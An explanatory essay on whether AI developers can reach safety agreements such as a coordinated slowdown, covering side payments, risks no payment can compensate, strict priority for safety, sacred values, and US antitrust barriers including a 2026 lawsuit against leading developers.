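# Cooperation among AI developers when safety concerns cannot be bought off with side payments

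## Safety agreements and the role of side payments

A safety agreement among AI developers is a joint commitment to limit the danger their work creates. The developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They might agree to slow down, test models in a common way before release, or adopt the same safeguards. But they compete for the same customers and disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so an agreement that one welcomes may leave another worse off.

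When an agreement would leave some parties worse off, economists' standard remedy is for those who gain to pay those who lose, so that they accept it. This transfer of money or another divisible good is called a *side payment*. The simplest form of cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of groups that can make enforceable deals, assumes that side payments are possible. They let a group share the gains from any agreement that raises its total payoff so that every member does better than with no agreement. AI developers may not be able to use side payments, and then some agreements that would raise their total payoff fail.

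In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind backed the call. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

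### What developers could agree on

The most ambitious agreements would cover *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Under pacing as Amodei describes it, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would also set common limits on the rate of progress.

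An agreement to limit the speed of AI development needs a measurable quantity to limit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable, as opposed to serving customers or doing safety research. A common rule sets the same share for every company. Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers instead stop together when an evaluation finds dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a company should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

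An agreement can also cover only testing. Sharma describes two such proposals. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, suggested that competitors get early access to each other's models and look for security risks before release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-wide standards body to do the testing. Agreements on common safeguards require even less of developers, at least commercially. The White House accord of September 2026 includes internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it leaves each signatory free to develop as fast as it likes.

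Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies can agree not to undercut each other on safety while continuing to compete in research. They still have to pay for testing, may have to sell a weaker product or leave a lucrative one unbuilt, and may lose the advantage of being first. It is unclear how much that advantage is worth. Askell and colleagues concede that companies that enter a market late often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, developers lose little by slowing down and need little compensation. Side payments are needed when at least one developer believes that being first is worth a great deal.

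### Why one firm's restraint benefits the others

An *externality* is an effect of one group's choices on the payoffs of people outside the group. Askell and colleagues give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Brake failure endangers pedestrians as well as the car's buyers. For the most capable AI models, the outsiders affected include the developer's competitors.

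In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what every laboratory has at stake, and each of three laboratories contributes a third of the total hazard. If one laboratory speeds up and adds an expected loss of 9, spread evenly over the three, it bears 3 and its rivals bear 6. If it slows down and removes the same expected loss, two thirds of the benefit goes to rivals that gave up nothing for it.

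Restraint also gives rivals a commercial advantage. In Gan's model, laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. Three evenly matched laboratories each have a one in three chance. If one falls a year behind the other two, its chance drops to about 17 percent and each rival's rises to about 42 percent.

The two effects together make a laboratory very reluctant to wait. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period of development, and asks how much of it one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts the delay. Laboratories that decide jointly require a reduction of 0.0025, while a laboratory that decides alone requires about 0.083, some 33 times as much. If it had to count all the hazard that its own research adds, and not just a third, it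 would require 0.0275. The remaining gap comes from the contest for the prize. Gan presents these figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of real companies or risks. They show how a company can share the fear of a catastrophe and still find it unprofitable to slow down by itself.

The less danger a developer sees, the less it benefits from a competitor's caution. If it thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, it will see little value in that caution apart from the customers it can pick up. The bargaining also leaves out the public. The joint optimum in Gan's model is the research share that is best for the laboratories, with no weight on what customers gain from new products or on the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Firms can have a common interest that harms consumers, such as ending a price war, and antitrust law exists to stop them from acting on it.

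### Players, payoffs and binding agreements

In the games discussed here, each *player* is an AI developer, and its *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for it overall. Whoever builds the model chooses what the payoff includes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it is profit. Two firms earn money until a disaster permanently ends the profits of both, and earlier money counts for more than later money. Askell and colleagues also treat companies mostly as profit-seekers, though they find the assumption implausible and use it as a kind of worst case. Some people who run companies care whether the product hurts anyone, and a payoff can include that concern too, but then it is no longer obvious that money can make up for every reduction in the payoff.

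A *coalition* is a group of developers that can make a binding agreement with each other, and the *grand coalition* contains all of them. An agreement is *binding* if somebody can enforce it, for instance a court that awards damages for a breach. The *disagreement point* is the list of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. Each party compares an offer with its own payoff on that list, so a developer that does well without a deal needs a better offer.

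Enforcement alone is sometimes enough to make a safety agreement work. Suppose two identical developers get 3 each if both go fast and 6 each if both go slow. If only one goes fast, it gets 8 and the slow one gets 1. Each does better by going fast, whether the other goes slow (8 instead of 6) or fast (3 instead of 1), so both go fast and get 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios applied to the AI industry in July 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A binding agreement to go slow raises each developer's payoff from 3 to 6, so neither has to pay the other to accept it.

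Describing the industry as a prisoner's dilemma is optimistic, because it assumes that every developer prefers a general slowdown to a general race. Askell and colleagues include the same condition when they define a collective action problem as one in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. This condition may not hold when developers disagree about risk.

### A deal that depends on a payment

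Let A be a cautious developer and C a commercial one. A thinks the danger is serious and would give up a good deal of revenue to reduce it. C also prefers less danger to more, but it expects to lose more in sales from a slowdown than it gains in safety. Without an agreement both go fast. The payoffs, which can be read as billions of dollars, are these:

| Outcome | A (cautious) | C (commercial) | Total |
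|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast (disagreement point) | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Both slow, no payment | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Both slow, A pays C 3.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 13 |

A slowdown raises A's payoff from 2 to 6 and lowers C's from 10 to 7. If A pays C an amount *t*, A ends up with 6 − *t* and C with 7 + *t*. A does better than it would by racing if *t* is below 4, and C does better if *t* is above 3. Any payment between 3 and 4 therefore leaves both better off than racing, and a payment of 3.5 splits the gain evenly.

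Without the payment, C gets 7 if it agrees to slow down and 10 if it refuses, so it refuses. A court that could enforce any contract would not help, because C does not want to sign this one. Both developers go fast, and the total payoff is one unit lower than it would have been with a slowdown.

Payments between 3 and 4 are acceptable to both sides because A gains more from the slowdown than C loses, so the total rises from 12 to 13. If the slowdown had left C with 5 instead of 7, the total would have fallen to 11. C would have asked for more than 5 and A would have offered less than 4, so the deal would have failed even if nothing prevented payment. A failed negotiation therefore does not prove that an obstacle to payment caused the failure.

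C might also agree without payment if it came to expect less than 7 from a race, instead of the 10 it expects now. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists shared losses among the conditions that favour cooperation and gives the nuclear power industry as an example. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the industry created and funded its own private regulator, which inspects plants and shares the results. An accident that frightens customers away from the whole AI industry could lead C to agree, as a payment from A would have, though it would be bad to have to wait for one.

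Writing A's payoffs as 2 and 6, on the same scale as C's, also makes a large assumption: that A can put a price on a lower risk of catastrophe, and that paying C a billion dollars lowers A's payoff by exactly as much as it raises C's. If a quarter of every payment were lost to taxes or legal costs, the most A would pay, 4, would reach C as 3. That would only cover C's loss, so neither side would gain and there would be no deal.

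### Refusing money and being unable to pay it

C would agree to the slowdown for a payment of 3.5, but the payment may not happen for several reasons. It may be illegal. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and The Business Times, in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, found it unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let companies coordinate their pace. The payment may also be legal but unenforceable, in which case A will not pay if C could take the 3.5 and then quietly speed up again. Finally, A may lack the cash, because much of what it gains from a slowdown is a lower chance of disaster, which brings in no money.

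A different obstacle appears when C offers to pay A. Suppose C proposes that both developers drop a safety test that delays their releases. C expects to earn 6 more without the test and offers A half of that gain. The transfer is legal, C has the money, and a court would enforce the contract. A still refuses because it believes the test lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and it will not accept the added risk for any sum.

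The two failures have different remedies, although from outside both look like the absence of a payment and a deal. A change in antitrust law, or a reliable way to check how fast a competitor is progressing, could make the slowdown possible again for A and C. Neither would make A give up the test. To persuade A, C would need evidence that the test does little good, or another safeguard to replace it.

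The obstacles also differ in scope. A ban on payments between competitors blocks all such payments, whatever they compensate for. A refusal comes from one party and usually covers one kind of loss. A will not give up its safety test for money, but it may accept payment for a delayed product or for the salaries of extra testers. Both obstacles can block the same agreement. The ban may then hide a refusal, because nobody finds out whether a developer would refuse an offer that its rivals are not allowed to make.

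## Risks for which no payment is enough

When the cautious developer A refuses to drop a safety test at any price, it may have one of four reasons. Extra money may matter less to A as the sums grow, so that C's offer is too small. The benefit A can get from money may have an upper limit that is too low to make up for the risk. A may rank safety strictly above money and compare sums of money only when the risks are equal. Or A may find any offer of money for safety offensive.

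C sees the same refusal each time, but the *largest compensable risk* differs. This is the highest added probability of catastrophe that a party would accept for some finite payment. To calculate it, economists assume that a party chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average payoff, or *utility*, of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

| Reason for refusing | Largest compensable risk | Does one utility number per outcome suffice? |
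|---|---|---|
| Money loses value as it accumulates | Any risk short of certainty | Yes |
| Utility from money has a ceiling | Depends on how close the party is to the ceiling | Yes |
| Safety has strict priority | Zero | No |
| The offer offends | Depends on what the other side offers | Yes, if the outcome includes how the other side obtained consent |

### Money that loses value

An extra $10,000 means much less to a millionaire than to a poor person. In a common model of this, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Enough doublings will raise utility to any level, so in this model some payment would make up for any risk short of certain death.

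The payment a person demands to accept a risk of death rises faster than the risk, even if every dollar is worth the same to them. Hammitt and Treich (2007) work out the simplest case in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. A person with wealth *w* who would otherwise be sure to survive, and who has no use for money after death, demands *xw*/(1 − *x*) to accept a probability *x* of dying. With wealth of $900,000, that is $100,000 for a risk of 10 percent, $900,000 for 50 percent and $8.1 million for 90 percent. The payment has to grow because the person becomes less likely to live to spend it, but it is infinite only when death is certain.

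Hammitt and Treich discuss a puzzle from the philosopher John Broome, in which a project will kill one construction worker. If nobody knows who will die, each worker may accept a modest sum for the small risk, and the project goes ahead. If the victim is known in advance, that worker may demand an infinite sum, which stops the project even though the number of deaths is the same. A developer can therefore truthfully say that no amount of money would make up for a catastrophe, yet accept a finite sum for a 1 percent chance of one.

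### A ceiling on utility

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the risk that AI kills everyone. He models a society whose reward is growth, but the same reasoning applies to a single person who receives a payment, such as the owner of developer A.

Let death have utility 0 and the owner's present life utility *u₀*. More consumption raises utility, but never above a ceiling *ū*. C offers a payment that would lift the owner's consumption to *c*, in exchange for an added probability *δ* of catastrophe. The owner survives with probability 1 − *δ*, and accepts if

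(1 − *δ*) × *u*(*c*) ≥ *u₀*.

However large the payment, *u*(*c*) stays below *ū*, so the left side stays below (1 − *δ*) × *ū*. If that product is no greater than *u₀*, no payment is large enough. Rearranging gives the largest compensable risk:

*δ* = 1 − *u₀*/*ū*.

A finite payment can compensate for any smaller risk, but not for a risk of exactly this size, because utility would reach its ceiling only if consumption were infinite.

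Jones calculates the ceiling from the value Americans place on their lives. They value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year on average, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. With that ratio, a standard utility function in macroeconomics becomes *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* = 1 is consumption today. Present life has utility 6 and the ceiling is 7, so the largest compensable risk is 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, or about 14.3 percent.

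For a smaller risk, setting (1 − *δ*)(7 − 1/*c*) equal to 6 gives the consumption the owner needs, *c* = (1 − *δ*)/(1 − 7*δ*). With logarithmic utility that gives life today the same value, *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, the owner needs *c* = exp(6*δ*/(1 − *δ*)). The table compares the two requirements as permanent multiples of present consumption.

| Added risk | With a ceiling: *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c* | Without a ceiling: *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c* |
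|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.95 |
| 14% | 43 | 2.66 |
| 50% | No amount is enough | 403 |

An owner whose utility has a ceiling and who consumes $40,000 a year would need $120,000 a year to accept a 10 percent risk, and about $1.7 million to accept 14 percent. The amount required exceeds anything a competitor could pay well before the risk reaches the level at which no payment is enough.

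At 1 percent, the two owners demand almost the same amount, which makes a ceiling hard to detect. Linnerooth (1979), in *The Value of Human Life*, describes attempts to infer the price of risk from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. These wages can show roughly what a life is worth to the people who take the jobs. But they mostly reflect small risks, so they provide little evidence about whether those people would accept a one-in-five risk at any price.

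The limit is lower still if the owner already faces a risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 30 percent, money can offset an increase of at most 10 percentage points, because even without the increase the payment would be useful in only 70 percent of cases. The limit also drops if the owner thinks human extinction is worse than a personal death. Valuing extinction at −7 instead of 0 lowers it from 1/7 to 1/14. Jones leaves this out of his model, in which a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could justify more caution.

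A refusal does not by itself show that no payment would be enough. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises total consumption, so AI's owners could in principle compensate a household that loses by it. The household may still prefer to stop AI development, even though stopping it permanently reduces the household's consumption by some share, because no market insures it against losing its income. A payment would help that household if someone could arrange it, but would not help A's owner with a risk above 1/7.

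### Jones's cutoffs and the value of longer life

Jones calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction that a society should accept in return for AI. In the model, without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. The results depend on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Utility is logarithmic when risk aversion is 1 and has a ceiling when it is above 1. The function 7 − 1/*c* corresponds to a risk aversion of 2.

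| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 7.1 percent. This is half the 1/7 in the owner's case, because a society that turns AI down still gets richer by 2 percent a year and so gives up less by refusing. Similarly, in a negotiation, the *u₀* in the formula is what a party gets at the disagreement point, so the largest compensable risk is smaller for a developer that expects to do well without a deal.

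Logarithmic utility leads to much bolder choices, but they are sensitive to small changes in the estimated risk. In a simpler version of the model, society runs a risky AI for as long as the growth is worth the danger. If each year brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction, a society with logarithmic utility should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies its consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, it should never start. Jones says he made up the two annual risks to illustrate the trade-off. Two developers with the same attitude to money could reach opposite decisions because their estimates of the annual risk differ by one percentage point.

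Longer life justifies taking more risk than money does. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff for a society with risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones writes that lower mortality comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so the ceiling on utility from consumption does not apply to it. By a rough calculation, most of the increase comes from discounting the future less. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year in addition to the 1 percent death rate, or 2 percent in total. Halving the death rate cuts the total to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more even if consumption never changes. For that gain, a society would accept a risk of up to one quarter, since three quarters of 4/3 is 1.

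Someone who gives more weight to the distant future should accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but much more if it also extends lives. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, reducing the discount rate to nearly zero lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in the first case and raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent in the second. Two developers who both care about future generations may therefore disagree about an acceptable risk mainly because they disagree about whether AI will extend lives. Evidence about what AI can do for health might settle that disagreement, but a payment would not.

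### Strict priority for safety

A party gives safety strict priority if it always chooses the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and considers money only to break ties. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, or lexical, because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) gives the example of an investor who first minimises the probability of ruin and then, among equally safe investments, maximises expected wealth.

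No single utility number can describe this investor. Suppose each dollar counts as 1 and ruin as a loss of *K*. However large *K* is, a probability of ruin smaller than 1/*K* lowers expected utility by less than 1, so the investor would accept it for a dollar. An investor who gives strict priority to avoiding ruin would refuse. Blume and colleagues instead use a list of utilities, here one for avoiding ruin and one for wealth, and compare the second only when the first is equal. A modeller can imitate strict priority with a very large *K* if the game has only a few fixed outcomes, but not if the players can make risks as small as they like.

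Giving strict priority to avoiding one outcome violates the *continuity axiom*, also called the Archimedean axiom. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson states the axiom for three outcomes, where A is better than B and B is better than C. It requires that some probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, make a person indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. For example, suppose B is a flourishing society, A is the same society with one person living a minute longer, and C is human extinction. Someone who gives strict priority to avoiding extinction will refuse the gamble at any *p* below 1. Stefánsson cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *maxipok* rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, as violating continuity in this way.

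A common objection is that people often take tiny risks of disaster for small gains. For example, someone who drops a £5 note will cross the road again to fetch it, though a car might kill them. Stefánsson replies that this habit does not make it irrational to refuse such a risk.

His own, more serious argument ranks all outcomes in small steps from best to worst and makes two assumptions about a person choosing between gambles. First, the person will give up an outcome for a high enough chance of the next better one, even if the gamble could instead lead to the next worse one. Second, whenever the bad result of a gamble gets one step worse, a higher chance of the good result can make up for it. Applied step by step, these assumptions lead the person to accept some small risk of the worst catastrophe for the slightest improvement. To keep strict priority, the person must hold that at some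 point on the scale a single step down is so bad that no improvement in the odds makes up for it.

It is at least possible to believe that human extinction is a point at which no payment is enough. It is much harder to believe that such a point exists for financial losses, or for accidents that differ only in the number of victims. Giving safety strict priority over revenue would also make it very hard to run a company. Almost any new model might slightly change the probability of a catastrophe, and revenue could then never influence whether to release it. A developer that sells products probably does not give safety strict priority in the literal sense.

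### When the offer gives offence

A *protected value*, or sacred value, is one that its holder refuses to trade for money. Offering money for it can backfire. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this by presenting hypothetical deals to end the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

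All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. Ginges and colleagues classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected a compromise no matter how much their people would gain. Forty-six percent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly four in five of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

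Each participant responded to one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the basic version of one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank in a two-state peace treaty. Another version added a payment from the United States to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them, and there would be no payment. Ginges and colleagues then measured anger and disgust at the deal and support for violent opposition to it.

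The added benefit reduced opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as ordinary economics would predict, but it increased outrage and support for violence among absolutists. The symbolic concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among absolutist students, and the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters among absolutist settlers. It did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were probably not responding to a better prospect of peace.

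The samples are large, and the issues mattered deeply to the participants. But the deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured reactions to a proposal, which may differ from the decision a negotiator would make. In some versions, the incentive was a life in peace and prosperity, with no cash. The experiments show that an offer can backfire, but they do not establish that a larger offer backfires more, because they compared an incentive with no incentive rather than small sums with large ones.

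Earlier laboratory work gives a reason to doubt how firmly people hold sacred values. According to Ginges and colleagues' summary, the participants were mostly North American students responding to invented scenarios. They reacted with outrage to exchanging a sacred value for money, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a *taboo trade-off*, but could accept trading one sacred value for another. Their commitments were also fairly easy to shift, which led some researchers to call such values "pseudosacred". The psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues found that many people who call a value absolute will allow exceptions when questioned about particular cases. These findings are compatible with the field experiments, since people may give up an absolute rule more readily in a laboratory than in a conflict that has shaped their lives. It is unclear whether a boardroom is more like the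 laboratory or the conflict.

An ordinary utility function can still describe someone who takes offence at an offer, provided that it depends on how the deal came about as well as on its terms. Suppose A's payoff is 6 with no deal and 5 if it drops its safety test for nothing, and C offers it 3 in cash to drop the test. If the cash only added to A's payoff, A would get 8 and accept. But if taking money for safety also lowers A's payoff by 4, through lost self-respect and staff trust, A gets 4, which is less than it would get by dropping the test for free. If that loss stays at 4 whatever the offer, A would still accept more than 5 in cash. If the loss grows as fast as the offer, no amount of cash will work, though a different kind of concession might.

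### Whether a company can refuse every price

One objection is that a company should accept any risk for a large enough payment, because its shareholders want returns and it has no life to lose and holds nothing sacred.

A company that cares only about profit should accept a risk of its own destruction for some finite payment. It values every dollar equally, and Hammitt and Treich's formula applies with the company's value in place of a person's wealth. A company worth $900 billion should accept a 10 percent chance of its own destruction for $100 billion, though that is a lot of money for a competitor to raise.

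However, shareholders also risk losing their lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that US agencies value an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For a company with a million American shareholders, a 1 percent risk of extinction would cost its owners $100 billion on top of any lost profit. Counting their lives therefore increases the payment needed to compensate them, but that payment is still finite.

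An absolute refusal is more likely to come from the people in charge. With utility 7 − 1/*c*, someone who consumes *c* times the average has a largest compensable risk of 1/(7*c*). For a founder who consumes 1,000 times the average, that is one in 7,000. It should then be almost impossible to pay very rich people to risk their lives, yet some of them run companies that build the technology they warn about. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. They may also believe the risk is tiny, hope that AI will lengthen their own lives, or want to be the ones who build it. We can infer little from a ceiling on the utility of money about how people with other main motives will act.

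A company might also adopt a safety policy that forbids it to release any model whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the revenue. While the rule stands, a competitor cannot buy an exemption, even if nobody at the company holds anything sacred. Blume and colleagues point out that preferences based on whether a constraint is met can be lexicographic. In this case, the company first rules out the options that exceed the limit and then maximises profit among the rest.

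But the directors who wrote the rule can usually rewrite it, and a large enough offer gives them a reason to. A developer also has an incentive to exaggerate how firm its rule is, because a rival that believes the claim may offer better terms. How reliable a company's refusal is depends on who can change the rule and what they would lose by changing it. The experiments on protected values cannot show how reliable such a refusal is, because their participants answered for themselves and their communities, not for a firm.

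### Paying to reduce a risk and being paid to accept one

A developer that will not accept a risk for any sum may still be willing to pay others to reduce the same risk. For example, the owner with utility 7 − 1/*c* and present consumption of 1 will pay to remove an existing risk *δ* until consumption falls to 1/(1 + 6*δ*). At that point, the owner is indifferent between living safely at the lower consumption and keeping the risk with consumption of 1.

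| Risk | Extra consumption demanded to accept it | Share of consumption given up to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 200% | 37.5% |
| 14% | 4,200% | 46% |
| 20% | No amount is enough | 55% |

The two columns diverge because a person can pay only what they have, while the compensation they demand has no such limit. Linnerooth reports a model in which the economists Philip Cook and Daniel Graham extend this to anything irreplaceable, such as a family dog or an ancestor's portrait. Its value lies between what the owner would pay to keep it and what they would demand to part with it. For their own life, a person would pay at most everything they own, and the compensation they would demand is infinite.

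A gap also appears in surveys and experiments. Slides published by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) report averages from a review by Tunçel and Hammitt (2014). In 41 experiments on health and safety, people demanded about five times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary private goods. Limited budgets cannot explain most of this gap if the risks were small, since the owner in the table would demand only slightly more to accept a 1 percent risk than they would pay to remove it. Reluctance to trade safety for money may explain part of it.

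The utility function that makes some risks impossible to compensate for can also justify very large payments for safety. Jones (2025) uses the same degree of risk aversion as the function 7 − 1/*c* to calculate how much a society should spend to make AI safer. If the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent and spending could halve it, the best amount is 15.8 percent of national income each year, even if people care only about themselves. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, although in a third of them the best amount was zero because the risk was very small or the spending did little good.

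A developer that gives safety strict priority over money would give up all its revenue for even the smallest reduction in the probability of catastrophe. A rival could exploit this by threatening to drop its own safeguards unless it was paid.

The most A's owner would pay to remove a risk differs from the least the owner would accept to bear it, so the outcome of a negotiation can depend on who has the right to decide. Suppose a safety test at C removes a 20 percent risk to A's owner, and dropping it would gain C an amount equal to 60 percent of the owner's consumption. If C is free to drop the test, A's owner would have to pay at least 60 percent of consumption to keep it but will pay at most 55 percent, so C drops it. If A has the right to insist on the test, C would have to compensate A's owner for the risk, and no sum is enough, so the test stays. With transferable payoffs, the developers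 would make the same decision about the test under either rule, and the rule would affect only who paid whom.

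## Legal and practical barriers to paying a competitor

In the example, the cautious developer A would pay up to 4 for a slowdown, and the commercial developer C would accept anything above 3. Under US law, which governs most of the leading developers, A and C probably could not make that contract. They could be liable for signing it, and a court would be unlikely to help A if C took the money and broke the deal.

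### How antitrust law treats a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban also requires an agreement, so a developer may slow down on its own for any reason, even if it hopes that its competitors will follow.

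Some kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without asking about their effects or the companies' reasons for making them. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, market division, bid rigging and output restrictions in this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as an output restriction, because competitors would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. Developers that agree to fund safety research jointly but set their own timetables are in a much better legal position than developers that promise to slow down together.

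Even under the rule of reason, it is a weak defence to argue that competition would be dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that exceptions to the Sherman Act for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing it. A lower risk of catastrophe is not in itself a benefit to competition, so developers would have to identify one, for instance that customers buy more from an industry whose products they trust.

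### Why a payment makes the agreement look worse

In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an agreement to pay a competitor to stay out of a market was unlawful on its face. HBJ and BRG had been competing in Georgia to prepare law graduates for the bar exam. HBJ agreed to leave the state, and BRG agreed not to compete with it elsewhere. BRG paid HBJ $100 per student, plus 40 percent of any revenue above $350 per student. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400.

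In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, alleged that the drug company Solvay had paid Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year to hold back a cheaper copy of Solvay's testosterone gel. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because Solvay had a patent, which can give its owner a right to exclude competitors. It held that a large payment without a good justification can still break the law, and noted that the companies could have settled by agreeing on a date for Actavis to enter the market, without a payment.

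A has no patent that entitles it to keep C's models off the market, so its payment would resemble BRG's more than Solvay's. A company normally gives a competitor billions of dollars only if it expects to earn them back, most obviously from customers who have less choice. A may be paying to lower the risk of catastrophe, but the transfer of 3.5 would look the same if A were paying to reduce competition. C also cannot claim that it would have slowed down for its own reasons if A had to pay it to do so.

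Under a safety standard without side payments, each developer bears its own costs and none shares its profits with a rival. This removes the most incriminating evidence, though the standard could still be illegal.

### The consumer lawsuit

Developers can be sued even when they have not paid each other. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want an injunction and three times the damages they can prove.

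With no leaked emails, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was risky.

It is uncertain whether this amounts to an agreement, since executives can endorse an idea without committing their companies to anything. However, Stan notes that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the companies had broken the law.

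### The debate over a waiver

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that developers need not wait for an exemption or for legislation. Altman is probably right about much of the joint work developers could do, such as comparing test methods, but a joint speed limit is much harder to defend. A would also need permission to pay C, and even the waiver Amodei requested would cover only conversations.

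AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a remark quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Department of Justice's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any developer with a concern, but he also thought existing law was sufficient.

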